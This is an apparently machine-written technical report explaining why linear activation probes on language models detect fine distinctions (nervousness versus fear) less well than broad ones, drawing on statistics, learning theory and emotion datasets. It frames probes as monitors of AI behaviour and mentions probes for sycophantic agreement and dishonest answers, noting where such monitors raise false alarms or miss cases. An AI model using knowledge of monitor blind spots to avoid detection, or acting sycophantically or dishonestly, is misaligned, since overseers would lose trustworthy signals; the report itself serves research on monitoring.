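# Why activation probes detect fine-grained distinctions within a category less well than broad distinctions between categories

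## What activation probes are and how their performance is scored

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the internal state of a neural network as its input and estimates whether a concept is present, for example whether a text is about computer science or whether its writer is afraid. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers first used probes to find out what language models learn in training, starting with grammatical properties such as parts of speech and verb tense. More recently, they have tried using probes as monitors. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, call probes a leading candidate for flagging unwanted behaviour, at a fraction of the cost of using a second model as the monitor.

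A monitor has to draw fairly fine distinctions, because one that reacts to every text about biology is of little use for catching the harmful requests among them. This report examines the claim that probes detect differences between members of one category less well than differences between whole categories. Whether that is true, and why, depends a good deal on what one measures.

### From a text to one vector

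A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a second step, which transforms each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each step adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at a given layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

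An activation is that vector for one token at one layer. A twenty-token comment therefore produces twenty activations at each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, or 640 in all.

The label, however, usually applies to the whole comment, so whoever builds the probe picks a layer and reduces its twenty activations to one, a step called pooling. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's activation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that this activation can serve as a summary because information in these models flows only forwards, so the final token's vector draws on everything before it. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, which dilutes a signal present in only a few of them. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each signal but is more sensitive to outliers. There are many other variants, and *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compares nineteen.

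The choice could matter more for narrow concepts than for topics. Most words in a passage about programming are likely to relate to the topic, but a single adjective may be the only sign of nervousness in a 400-token passage. Mean pooling gives that adjective's own activation one four-hundredth of the weight, though later tokens' activations may also contain some information about it.

### Training a linear probe

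Training starts from texts that people or another model have labelled as containing the concept (positives) or lacking it (negatives). The researcher runs each text through the model, records the activations at the chosen layer and pools them. Each text is now a vector *h* with a label. A linear probe consists of a weight vector *w*, as long as *h*, and one further number *b*, the bias. Its score for a text is

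*s* = *w*·*h* + *b* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Training means choosing *w* and *b* so that positives score high and negatives low. The usual method is logistic regression. It squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), treats the result as the probability that the concept is present, and adjusts *w* and *b* to make the following loss small, in the form that Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, give:

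loss = − (average of log σ(*s*) over positives) − (average of log(1 − σ(*s*)) over negatives)

A confident mistake increases the loss far more than a hesitant one. A simpler method, which needs no optimisation, subtracts the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives and uses the difference as *w*. Whatever the two groups have in common on average cancels out.

The probe flags a text when its score is above a set threshold. With logistic regression, people often use σ(*s*) = 0.5, which is the same as *s* = 0. Suppose activations had only three numbers, with *h* = (2, 1, −1), *w* = (0.5, −1, 0.25) and *b* = 0.5. Then *s* = 1 − 1 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25 and σ(*s*) is about 0.56, so the probe would flag the text with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.6.

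Geometrically, *w* is a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along it. Two texts get the same score if their activations differ only at right angles to *w*, however large the difference is.

A probe also needs to be tested on texts it wasn't trained on, because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples can usually fit its labels perfectly, even if the labels are meaningless. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a probe for ambition from 11,854 short texts, using 70 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for the test. Another common check, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does.

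### Broad and fine-grained distinctions

A broad distinction is a difference between categories, such as computer science and Shakespeare, while a fine-grained distinction is a difference between members of one category. Emotions are a convenient example because a large dataset already arranges them in levels. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) built this dataset, *GoEmotions*, by having people label about 58,000 English Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". They then grouped the emotions in two ways.

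| Level | Labels | Where a nervous comment belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4: positive, negative, ambiguous, neutral | negative |
| Family | 7: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise, neutral | fear |
| Emotion | 28: the 27 emotions and neutral | nervousness |

In this scheme, the distinction between nervous and joyful comments is broad, and the one between nervous and fearful comments is fine-grained. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) train linear probes on the same 36,308 comments under all three nested sets of labels, so that only the fineness of the labels changes.

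People use "fine-grained" for at least three different properties. It can mean that two concepts are close in meaning. For example, the raters' instructions for GoEmotions define fear as "Being afraid or worried" and nervousness as "Apprehension, worry, anxiety", so a comment that expresses worry fits both.

It can also mean that a concept is rare, because dividing a category more finely leaves fewer examples in each part. Of the comments that Iyer and colleagues use, 12,823 are neutral, 85 express nervousness and 39 express grief.

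A low score can also mean that human labellers dispute the concept. Demszky and colleagues compared each rater's judgments with the average judgment of the others, and found the lowest agreement on grief and nervousness. Disagreement and rarity do not always go together. Raters agree relatively well on fear, though it is an infrequent label, and relatively poorly on annoyance, though it is a frequent one. Nervousness is a natural example, but a low score on it is hard to interpret because it is close to a neighbouring emotion, rare and disputed, and any of the three could be the cause.

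### What the probe has to tell the concept apart from

A probe is named after its positive examples, but what it has to detect also depends on its negatives. If a researcher trains a "nervousness probe" with programming questions as negatives, any sign of emotional talk is enough to separate the two groups. These are off-topic negatives, which share neither the topic nor the concept with the positives. If the negatives are fearful comments, the probe has to detect whatever distinguishes nervousness from fear. These are same-topic negatives, which share the topic but lack the concept. A probe that scores well against one kind of negative may not score well against the other.

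Methods for making negative examples vary even within a single study. For seven of the seventeen concepts in PoolBench, including hedging and legal formality, Agarwal makes negatives by rewriting the positive passage to remove or replace the wording that signals the concept. For the other ten, the negatives are passages from different domains.

Bajwa and Poesio make a greater effort to include look-alikes among their negatives. Their sycophancy probe is meant to detect when a model agrees with a user's false claim. In 29 percent of their negatives, the model honestly agreed with a user who was right. Those replies read just like sycophantic ones, so a probe that had learned only to recognise agreement would misclassify them. Researchers must also choose negatives for testing, and these need not resemble the training negatives.

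### The scores

Suppose a probe for nervousness goes through 1,000 comments, of which 100 are nervous, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not nervous | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of all comments that are nervous, is 10 percent. Recall is the share of nervous comments that the probe flags, 80/100 or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of the other comments that it flags, 90/900 or 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are nervous, 80/170 or 0.47. It would be lower if nervous comments were rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 0.89, slightly below the 0.90 that a probe would reach by never flagging anything.

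F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It is 0.59 for the "nervous" class and 0.94 for the "not nervous" class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.76. With 28 labels, macro F1 averages 28 F1 scores, so grief, with 39 comments, counts as much as neutral, with 12,823.

A second formula, also called macro F1, averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. It gives 0.78 for the table above, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) notes that macro F1 still depends on prevalence, because precision does. It also shows that guessing can score at most one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.25 for four sentiments and about 0.04 for 28 emotions. Some fall in macro F1 is therefore expected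 as labels get finer, whatever the activations contain.

Unlike these scores, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect ranking. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a nervous and a non-nervous comment. In 80 × 810 = 64,800 of them, the probe flags only the nervous comment, so the order is right. In 20 × 90 = 1,800, it flags only the non-nervous comment, so the order is wrong. In the remaining 23,400 pairs, both comments fall on the same side of the threshold, so we would need their underlying scores to know the order. Counting those pairs as half right gives an AUROC of 0.85, but the true value could be anywhere between 0.72 and 0.98.

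Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, stress that AUROC does not change with prevalence. This makes it the fairer measure for comparing a common concept with a rare one, but it gives little indication of how many false alarms a monitor would raise on a given day.

### The claim, and where the difficulty might lie

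If the claim is correct, probes that separate two members of one category should have a lower AUROC on new texts, on average, than probes that separate members of different categories, when the model, layer, pooling rule, training method and number of labelled texts are the same. A probe used as a monitor should also flag a larger share of same-topic negatives than of off-topic negatives at any fixed threshold. If fine-grained pairs did as well as broad pairs under these conditions, the claim would be wrong, or at least much too general.

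If the gap is real, it may come from the model's representation. The model may compute nearly the same activation for a nervous comment as for a fearful one, in which case no probe could distinguish the two well. But a low score does not establish this, because, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note, a linear probe also fails when the network encodes the concept non-linearly. Barez and colleagues list "the property is not encoded" among the conclusions that low accuracy cannot support. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, describes how researchers have often drawn that conclusion anyway.

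Alternatively, the activations may contain the difference, but the probe fails to learn it because the training data has too few positive examples or only off-topic negative ones, or because pooling obscures the signal. In that case, a better probe on the same activations would close some of the gap.

Disagreement among the people who labeled the data may also lower a probe's score. Most comments in GoEmotions had three raters and some had five, but at least three raters agreed on an emotion for only 31 percent of comments. Where careful raters disagree, a probe cannot match the recorded label every time, however good the activations are. The probe should score higher on comments where the raters were unanimous.

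Finally, the gap may come from the scoring. A probe could rank nervous comments just as accurately as joyful ones and still have lower precision on them because they are rarer. Such a gap would appear in precision or macro F1 but not in AUROC.

Several of these can operate at once. For example, having only 85 nervous comments gives a probe little to learn from and also lowers its precision at any given false positive rate. If a comparison changes the concept, its frequency and its negatives together, we can't tell from it which change lowered the probe's performance.

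## Statistical theory: why a small difference between classes is hard to read

A probe can separate two classes more easily when their average activations are far apart compared with how much activations vary within each class. A simple additive model shows why that distance tends to be smaller between classes in the same category, and how a probe can score very well while still reacting mainly to the topic.

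### The topic cancels

Suppose that a text's pooled activation is the sum of three parts:

*h* = *t* + *c* + *e*

Here *t* is the topic part, which is the same for every text in the category, and *c* is the part specific to the concept. The noise, *e*, covers everything else that makes one text's activation differ from another's, such as length, vocabulary and what the writer is nervous about. It averages to zero over many texts.

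The average activation of nervous comments is then *t*(emotion) + *c*(nervousness), and that of fearful comments is *t*(emotion) + *c*(fear). Subtracting one from the other leaves *c*(nervousness) − *c*(fear). The topic part cancels, so the probe can use only the differentiating feature. The topic parts of nervous comments and programming questions also differ, so there the probe can use that difference as well. If the two differences are at right angles, their squared lengths add, by Pythagoras's theorem. With a differentiating feature of length 2 and a topic difference of length 4, the averages are √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.47 apart.

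Variation within each class remains as noise, and the probe has to detect the small difference between classes against it. For example, nervous comments about exams still differ from nervous comments about illness.

This is a model, not a finding about networks. It implies only that two members of the same category have one source of difference, while members of different categories have two. It does not specify how large the differentiating feature is, so two members of a category could still differ enough for a probe to separate them almost perfectly.

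### From separation to error

A linear probe turns each activation into a single score, so its performance depends on how the scores of the two classes overlap. Separation, *D*, is the gap between the two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of scores within a class. Assume that both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread. A threshold halfway between the averages is then *D*/2 spreads away from each, and the probe misclassifies the tail of each bell that reaches past it:

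error = Φ(−*D*/2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The formula assumes the two classes are equally common. Feng (2026) derives it for the best possible linear rule in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, and *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2018) gives the same result.

AUROC follows from a similar argument. Take a random positive and a random negative and subtract the second score from the first. The result is *D* spreads on average, and its own spread is √2 times as large as that of a single score, because two independent sources of noise have gone into it. The probability that it is above zero, meaning that the positive scores higher, is

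AUROC = Φ(*D*/√2)

The neuroscience paper *Dissociation of Attentional State and Behavioral Outcome Using Local Field Potentials* gives the same relation in different notation. The largest *D* in its recordings was about 0.3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.58.

The last column of the table below is for a threshold at which the probe flags 1 percent of negatives, which is closer to the threshold a real monitor would use.

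| *D* | Error at the midpoint | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 95% |

Halving *D* from 4 to 2 cuts recall at the strict threshold from 95 to 37 percent, and precision also falls if the concept is rare. AUROC only drops from 0.998 to 0.92, which still looks like a good score. AUROC also hardly changes once *D* is above 4. If a probe separates one pair of classes with *D* = 4 and another with *D* = 6, both AUROCs are at least 0.998, so comparing them would miss most of the difference in separation.

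Assuming equal spread is convenient, but the two classes probably differ in spread. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives a formula that allows for this, AUROC = Φ(gap/√(1 + σ²)), where σ is the spread of the positives, and both σ and the gap are measured in units of the negatives' spread. With a gap of 2 and positives that vary twice as much as negatives, AUROC is 0.81 instead of 0.92. Feng also shows that the best boundary between two bell-shaped classes is generally curved when they vary in different ways, in which case no linear probe uses all the information in the activation.

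### A probe that mostly reads the topic

Strictly speaking, *D* belongs to a particular probe and a particular pair of classes, so it changes with the choice of negatives.

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. The first measures the topic and the second measures the concept, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 1. Positives average (4, 2) because they have both the topic and the concept. Same-topic negatives average (4, 0), and off-topic negatives average (0, 0).

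With enough data, a difference-of-means probe trained against off-topic negatives has the direction (4, 2) − (0, 0) = (4, 2), which gives the topic twice the weight of the concept. Dividing by the length of this vector, 4.47, keeps the noise in the score at 1. On average, positives then score (4×4 + 2×2)/4.47 = 4.47 and off-topic negatives score 0, so *D* is 4.47 and the midpoint threshold is 2.24. On a test set built like the training set, the probe catches 99 percent of positives and flags 1 percent of off-topic negatives.

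Same-topic negatives, however, score (4×4 + 2×0)/4.47 = 3.58 on average, far above the threshold, so the probe flags 91 percent of them. Its *D* against these negatives is only 4.47 − 3.58 = 0.89.

Training against same-topic negatives gives the direction (4, 2) − (4, 0) = (0, 2), which has no topic component at all.

| | Trained against off-topic negatives | Trained against same-topic negatives |
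|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 99% | 84% |
| Same-topic negatives flagged | 91% | 16% |
| Off-topic negatives flagged | 1% | 16% |
| *D* against same-topic negatives | 0.89 | 2 |
| *D* against off-topic negatives | 4.47 | 2 |

The second probe misses more positives and raises more false alarms on off-topic text, because it does not use the topic as a clue. Which probe is better depends on the text it will be used on.

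Moving the threshold does not fix the first probe. When the threshold is set so that each probe flags only 1 percent of same-topic negatives, the first probe's recall falls to 8 percent, compared with 37 percent for the second. The first probe's score mostly measures the topic, so raising its threshold mainly selects texts with a stronger topic signal.

In this example the activations are identical for both probes, so the gap between a *D* of 0.89 and a *D* of 2 comes entirely from the training data. The gap between 2 and 4.47 reflects how far apart the classes lie in the activations, so no choice of negative training examples can close it.

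*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in real models. It compares activations for modified and unmodified prompts across six dimensions of what it calls functional metacognition. The raw differences between averages nearly all point the same way, because they are dominated by a shared signal that the prompt has been modified. Training probes gives a separate direction for each dimension. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, the average cosine similarity between these directions is 0.05, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. This low similarity is weaker evidence than the contrast with the raw differences, because any two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are close to a right angle.

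### Weak differences need more data

So far the probe has used the true class averages. In practice it uses estimates from a limited number of texts, and the errors in these estimates interfere with detecting a weak difference much more than with detecting a strong one.

Take a difference-of-means probe with *n* examples per class and *d* numbers in each activation, and let the noise have a spread of 1 in every direction. In each coordinate, the estimated difference between the averages is off by about √(2/*n*). That is tiny, but there are *d* coordinates, and over all of them the errors add up to a squared length of 2*d*/*n*. The true difference has a squared length of *D*². The probe's direction is the sum of the two, so part of it is signal and the rest is an accident of the sample. Its error on new texts is about

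Φ(−*D*² / (2√(*D*² + 2*d*/*n*)))

This is the case with equal class sizes of a theorem by Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*. If *n* is very large, the formula reduces to Φ(−*D*/2). For *d* = 4,096, the vector length in Llama-3-8B, it gives the following errors:

| | *n* = 100 | *n* = 10,000 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 4 | 21% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
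| *D* = 2 | 41% | 18% | 16% |

With 100 examples per class, 2*d*/*n* is 82. If *D*² is only 4, about 95 percent of the probe's direction, by squared length, is sampling error. The probe is wrong 41 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, though an error of 16 percent is possible with the same activations. The weaker difference needs about 3,900 examples per class to reach the 21 percent error that the stronger difference reaches with 100. Narrow concepts rarely have that many examples. Only 85 of the GoEmotions comments that Iyer and colleagues use express nervousness.

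So a low score on a narrow concept can come from a shortage of data even if the network represents the concept fairly well. Fan and Fan demonstrate this in a simulation with 4,500 features, of which only about 90 differ between the classes, and 30 training examples per class. Their classifier is a difference-of-means rule that also divides each feature by its variance. Its error is 25 percent with all 4,500 features, but about 1 percent with only the few that differ most clearly in the training data. The discarded features contained almost no information about the class, and estimating their averages had only added noise.

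The same remedy may not work on activations. It relies on the difference between classes being confined to a few coordinates, whereas a concept's direction may involve most of the 4,096 numbers in an activation. Dropping some of them would then discard signal along with noise.

### Why real activations depart from the formula

The formula assumes equally strong noise in all directions, but activations vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) measured this in the feed-forward parts of language models. If we rank the directions by variance, the *k*-th has a variance roughly proportional to 1/*k*^α, where α is about 1.1 to 1.3 in LLaMA-type models.

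When the noise is uneven, the term 2*d*/*n* becomes 2/*n* times the sum of the squared variances of all directions, where each variance is measured relative to the variance along the class difference. Uneven noise can make the probe's task much easier. For example, if only 50 of the 4,096 directions have a variance of 1, the rest have 0.01, and the class difference lies along one of the 50, the sum is about 50 instead of 4,096. With *D* = 2 and 100 examples per class, the error is then 19 percent, compared with 41 percent when the noise is equal in all directions.

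But it can also make the task harder. If we add one direction with a variance of 100 that is unrelated to the concept, its squared variance of 10,000 exceeds the sum of all the others, and the formula gives an error of 44 percent. With only one such direction, though, the result varies a lot from sample to sample. A single strong, irrelevant source of variation, perhaps text length, can increase a difference-of-means probe's error more than thousands of weak ones.

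*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes a general theory for this kind of classifier. It summarises the unevenness in one number, the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. This ratio equals *d* when all *d* directions vary equally and approaches 1 when one direction dominates. If 4,096 directions followed the power law above, it would be between 10 and 26. For a given total noise, the theory predicts fewer errors when the noise is spread over more directions, and more errors when it lines up with the difference between the classes. The predictions matched the errors of classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on activations from an image-recognition network, with one, two or five examples per class.

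St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, applied the theory to human brain activity. For roughly a million pairs of visual concepts, they trained classifiers on five examples of each concept, using brain responses that a neural network had predicted. In every brain region they examined, the classifiers made fewer errors when the two concepts were further apart in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. This is close to the comparison needed to test the claim about probes, because the number of examples and the type of classifier stayed the same throughout. But the study used images and brain responses, so it can't settle whether the claim holds for language models.

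Some evidence also suggests that language-model probes need far less data than the equal-noise formula implies. With ten examples per class and *D* = 4, the formula predicts an error of 39 percent. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonest answers on 1 to 10 positive examples and concluded that this can be enough when negative examples are plentiful. They caution that spam is a relatively simple concept for current models. Its *D* may be so large that we can learn little from the result about fear and nervousness.

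Their experiment does support one prediction. With unequal class sizes, the sampling error depends on *d*/*n*₁ + *d*/*n*₂, so even unlimited negatives would only halve the sampling error of a balanced training set with the same number of positives. Extra negatives should therefore help most when sampling error is large, but they can never fully make up for missing positives. On the spam task, using 1,750 negatives instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 when there were 1 to 10 positives. With 50 to 150 positives, the average gain was zero.

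### Large variance does not hide a difference

A linear probe can ignore variation along a direction by giving that direction a weight of zero. So the topic, or some other strong signal, can take up most of the variance in the activation without making a narrow concept hard to read.

The difference-of-means probe is vulnerable to strong noise because it takes no account of how much each direction varies. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does. It multiplies the difference between the averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how much each direction varies and which directions vary together. If the directions vary independently, this simply means dividing each coordinate of the difference by its variance, and the separation of the resulting probe is given by

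*D*² = (δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)²

where δ is the difference between the averages in one direction and σ is the spread of the noise there. A direction without a difference adds zero to this sum, however large its σ. If its noise is correlated with the noise elsewhere, it can even help, because the probe can use it to subtract noise from the directions that matter.

In the two-axis example, if half of the negatives are same-topic and half are off-topic, their average is (2, 0). The difference of means is then (2, 2), and a probe along that direction has a *D* of 1.41 against same-topic negatives. The mix also gives the negatives a variance of 5 on the topic axis, where the positives have 1. LDA averages these variances to 3 and divides the topic difference by the result, so the extra variance lowers the weight on topic and the direction becomes (2/3, 2). Its *D* is 1.90 against same-topic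 negatives, close to the maximum of 2, and 3.16 against off-topic ones.

LDA requires an estimate of the covariance matrix. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimate has no inverse. *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis* describes the standard rule as failing completely in that situation, though some versions of LDA simplify the matrix or estimate the direction without it.

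With enough data, LDA has a considerable advantage over difference of means. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after a model's answer to a trivia question and trained probes to detect whether that word was the right verdict, using several hundred training examples per dimension. In Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, difference of means reached a validation AUROC of 0.657 and LDA reached 0.767. If the scores are bell-shaped, *D* rises from about 0.6 to 1.0 with the same model and labels. The gains in the other two models were roughly similar.

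Two of their results limit the conclusion. Small non-linear probes did better still, at 0.814 in Gemma, so the linear probes missed some of the information. The task may favour non-linear probes, since a linear one can succeed only if the model has already combined the added word with its own assessment of the answer. And in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the plain difference of means beat all the other probes on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects that none of the probes had been trained on, so a closer fit to the training data does not always carry over to new data.

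Irrelevant variance still increases the number of examples a classifier needs. In a theoretical model in *When predict can also explain* (2024), adding irrelevant noise dimensions increases the error of a classifier based on class averages. For any finite amount of such noise, the error goes to zero as the number of examples grows, because this model has no noise along the difference between the classes. More data can't remove noise that does lie along that difference.

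Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found an extreme case in real activations. In some layers of Qwen3-8B, BLOOM-7.1B and SmolLM3-3B, two directions account for 98 percent of the variance. Probes given only those two directions identify the language of a text at close to chance. Probes given the other directions, which hold the remaining 2 percent of the variance, are right at least 99 percent of the time, and probes given the full activation are right at least 96 percent of the time. The ten languages include French, Spanish and Portuguese, which belong to the same family, and a probe could not be this accurate if it often confused them.

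## How models represent a category and its members

The length of the differentiating feature has so far been a free parameter, but in a real network it depends on training. There are theoretical reasons to expect training to favour broad contrasts over fine ones.

### Why a network learns broad contrasts first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analyse a simple network whose input identifies an item, such as a canary, and whose output lists the item's properties, such as being able to fly. The hidden layer between them corresponds to a model's activations. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so two layers can't represent anything that one couldn't, but they learn differently. If training starts from small random weights, the learning equations have an exact solution.

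Their example has four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. In a slightly fuller version of it, each item has three properties. All four items grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. And each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Counting the properties that two items share gives this similarity matrix:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
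|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A contrast gives each item a number. The animal–plant contrast, for example, is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying the matrix by this contrast gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the canary, and the result for each of the other three items is also three times its original number. This factor of 3 is the contrast's eigenvalue, which measures how much of the similarity between items the contrast accounts for. The canary–salmon contrast, (1, −1, 0, 0), has an eigenvalue of 3 − 2 = 1.

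As training goes on, the strength of each contrast in the network rises along an S-shaped curve from a tiny starting value *a*₀ to a final value *s*, which is the square root of the eigenvalue. It comes within *a*₀ of that final value after a time of

*t* = (τ/*s*) × ln(*s*/*a*₀)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. With *a*₀ = 0.001, this gives:

| Contrast | Pattern | Eigenvalue | *s* | Time to learn |
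|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7 | 2.65 | 3.0τ |
| Animal–plant | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 3 | 1.73 | 4.3τ |
| Canary–salmon | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 6.9τ |
| Oak–rose | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 6.9τ |

At time 3τ, the animal–plant contrast is at 95 percent of its final strength and the canary–salmon contrast is at 29 percent. The network's output for "can fly" is then 0.63 for the canary, 0.34 for the salmon and 0.01 for the oak. The output is close to correct for the oak, but for the salmon it is still about half the canary's value. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and compare them to children's belief that worms have bones.

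The order in which a network learns the contrasts depends on its depth as well as on the data. A network with a single layer of weights learns them all at nearly the same time.

The strength of each contrast also depends on how similar the items are. In a matrix like the one above, the eigenvalue of the broad contrast exceeds that of the fine contrast by twice the difference between similarity within a category and similarity across categories. The broad contrast is therefore stronger whenever members of a category are more similar to each other than to members of other categories, which is close to what people mean by a category. However, Saxe and colleagues construct a hierarchy in which the narrowest categories differ sharply from one another, and there the fine contrasts are stronger.

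### From learning order to a trained network

A contrast that a network learns late can still be strong by the end of training. The table below gives the distances between items in the hidden layer of the four-item network, halfway through training and at the end.

| | At 3τ | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Canary to oak | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| Canary to salmon | 0.76 | 1.41 |
| Ratio | 0.55 | 0.86 |

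After training, a model's representations of two animals are almost as far apart as those of an animal and a plant. If this distance were the only factor, probes on a well-trained model would detect fine distinctions with little trouble.

Real models are trained for a limited time, though, and language contains contrasts far weaker than canary against salmon. A contrast with *s* = 0.1 would need 46τ. Some narrow contrasts in a language model may therefore be only partly learned when training ends. This is a conjecture consistent with the theory, but Saxe and colleagues did not measure it.

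Their theory also describes categories that a network never learns. Suppose a dataset has *N*ₒ items and *N*_f properties, mostly noise, and hides in it a category of *K*ₒ items that tend to share *K*_f properties. An item in the category has each of these properties with probability *p*, while the background probability is *q*. The coherence of the category is

*C* = ((*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*))) × *K*ₒ*K*_f / √(*N*ₒ*N*_f)

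and if *C* is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. Take 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with the first factor equal to 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. One of 20 items and 20 properties has a coherence of 0.32, and its properties would have to stand out from the background more than three times as strongly. A small category with few distinguishing marks may thus leave no trace in the network, and a probe would then have nothing to find.

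It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. The network in the theory is linear, it is trained on every item equally often, and each training example includes the correct list of properties. A language model is non-linear and learns by predicting the next token of ordinary text, where some words are far more common than others. Linearity may be the least important of these differences. Saxe and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which a non-linear network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

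The form of the training data is a more serious obstacle. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, note that theories like this one leave out the structure of the data distribution and so don't apply to models that learn from raw text. Their theory starts from text instead. Words close together in the WordNet hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", tend to appear near each other in text more often than their separate frequencies would predict. On average, this excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy.

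Word2vec, an older method that assigns one vector to each word, in effect finds the eigenvectors of a matrix of these co-occurrence measurements and keeps those with the largest eigenvalues. Nava and Wyart prove that if the measurements depend only on distance in a regular tree, and decrease as that distance grows, the leading eigenvectors separate the broad branches first and then progressively finer ones. In a tree of seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish), their fitted curve gives an eigenvalue of about 2.7 for plants against animals and 1.8 for birds against fish. The words are therefore spread about 23 percent more widely along the broad contrast than along the fine one.

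Unlike the delay in Saxe and colleagues' network, this difference remains after training. The theory also implies that vectors with too few entries lose the finest contrasts altogether, because word2vec keeps only as many eigenvectors as a vector has entries.

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 small trees from each of many parts of WordNet. In word2vec, the leading contrasts matched the predicted ones much better than they did after the words were randomly shuffled. The same was true in Google's Gemma 2B for the unembedding vectors, which the model uses at its output to score each word as a possible next token. However, a word's unembedding vector is the same in every text, while a probe for nervousness reads activations that depend on the context of a whole comment. The theory does not cover those activations.

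A smaller eigenvalue also does not determine how hard a contrast is to read, because that depends on the spread within classes as well as the gap between them, and both theories cover only the gap. A fine contrast 23 percent weaker than a broad one would be just as easy for a probe to read if the noise along its direction were also 23 percent smaller.

### Members at right angles to their category

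If the difference between a category's members has a separate direction from the category itself, a probe can in principle read that difference without interference from the category. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that language models have this structure. They start from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction, and that moving a vector along that direction makes the concept more likely in the output without affecting unrelated concepts. Moving from "bird" to "fish" should then change which kind of animal the output names, but not the probability that it names an animal.

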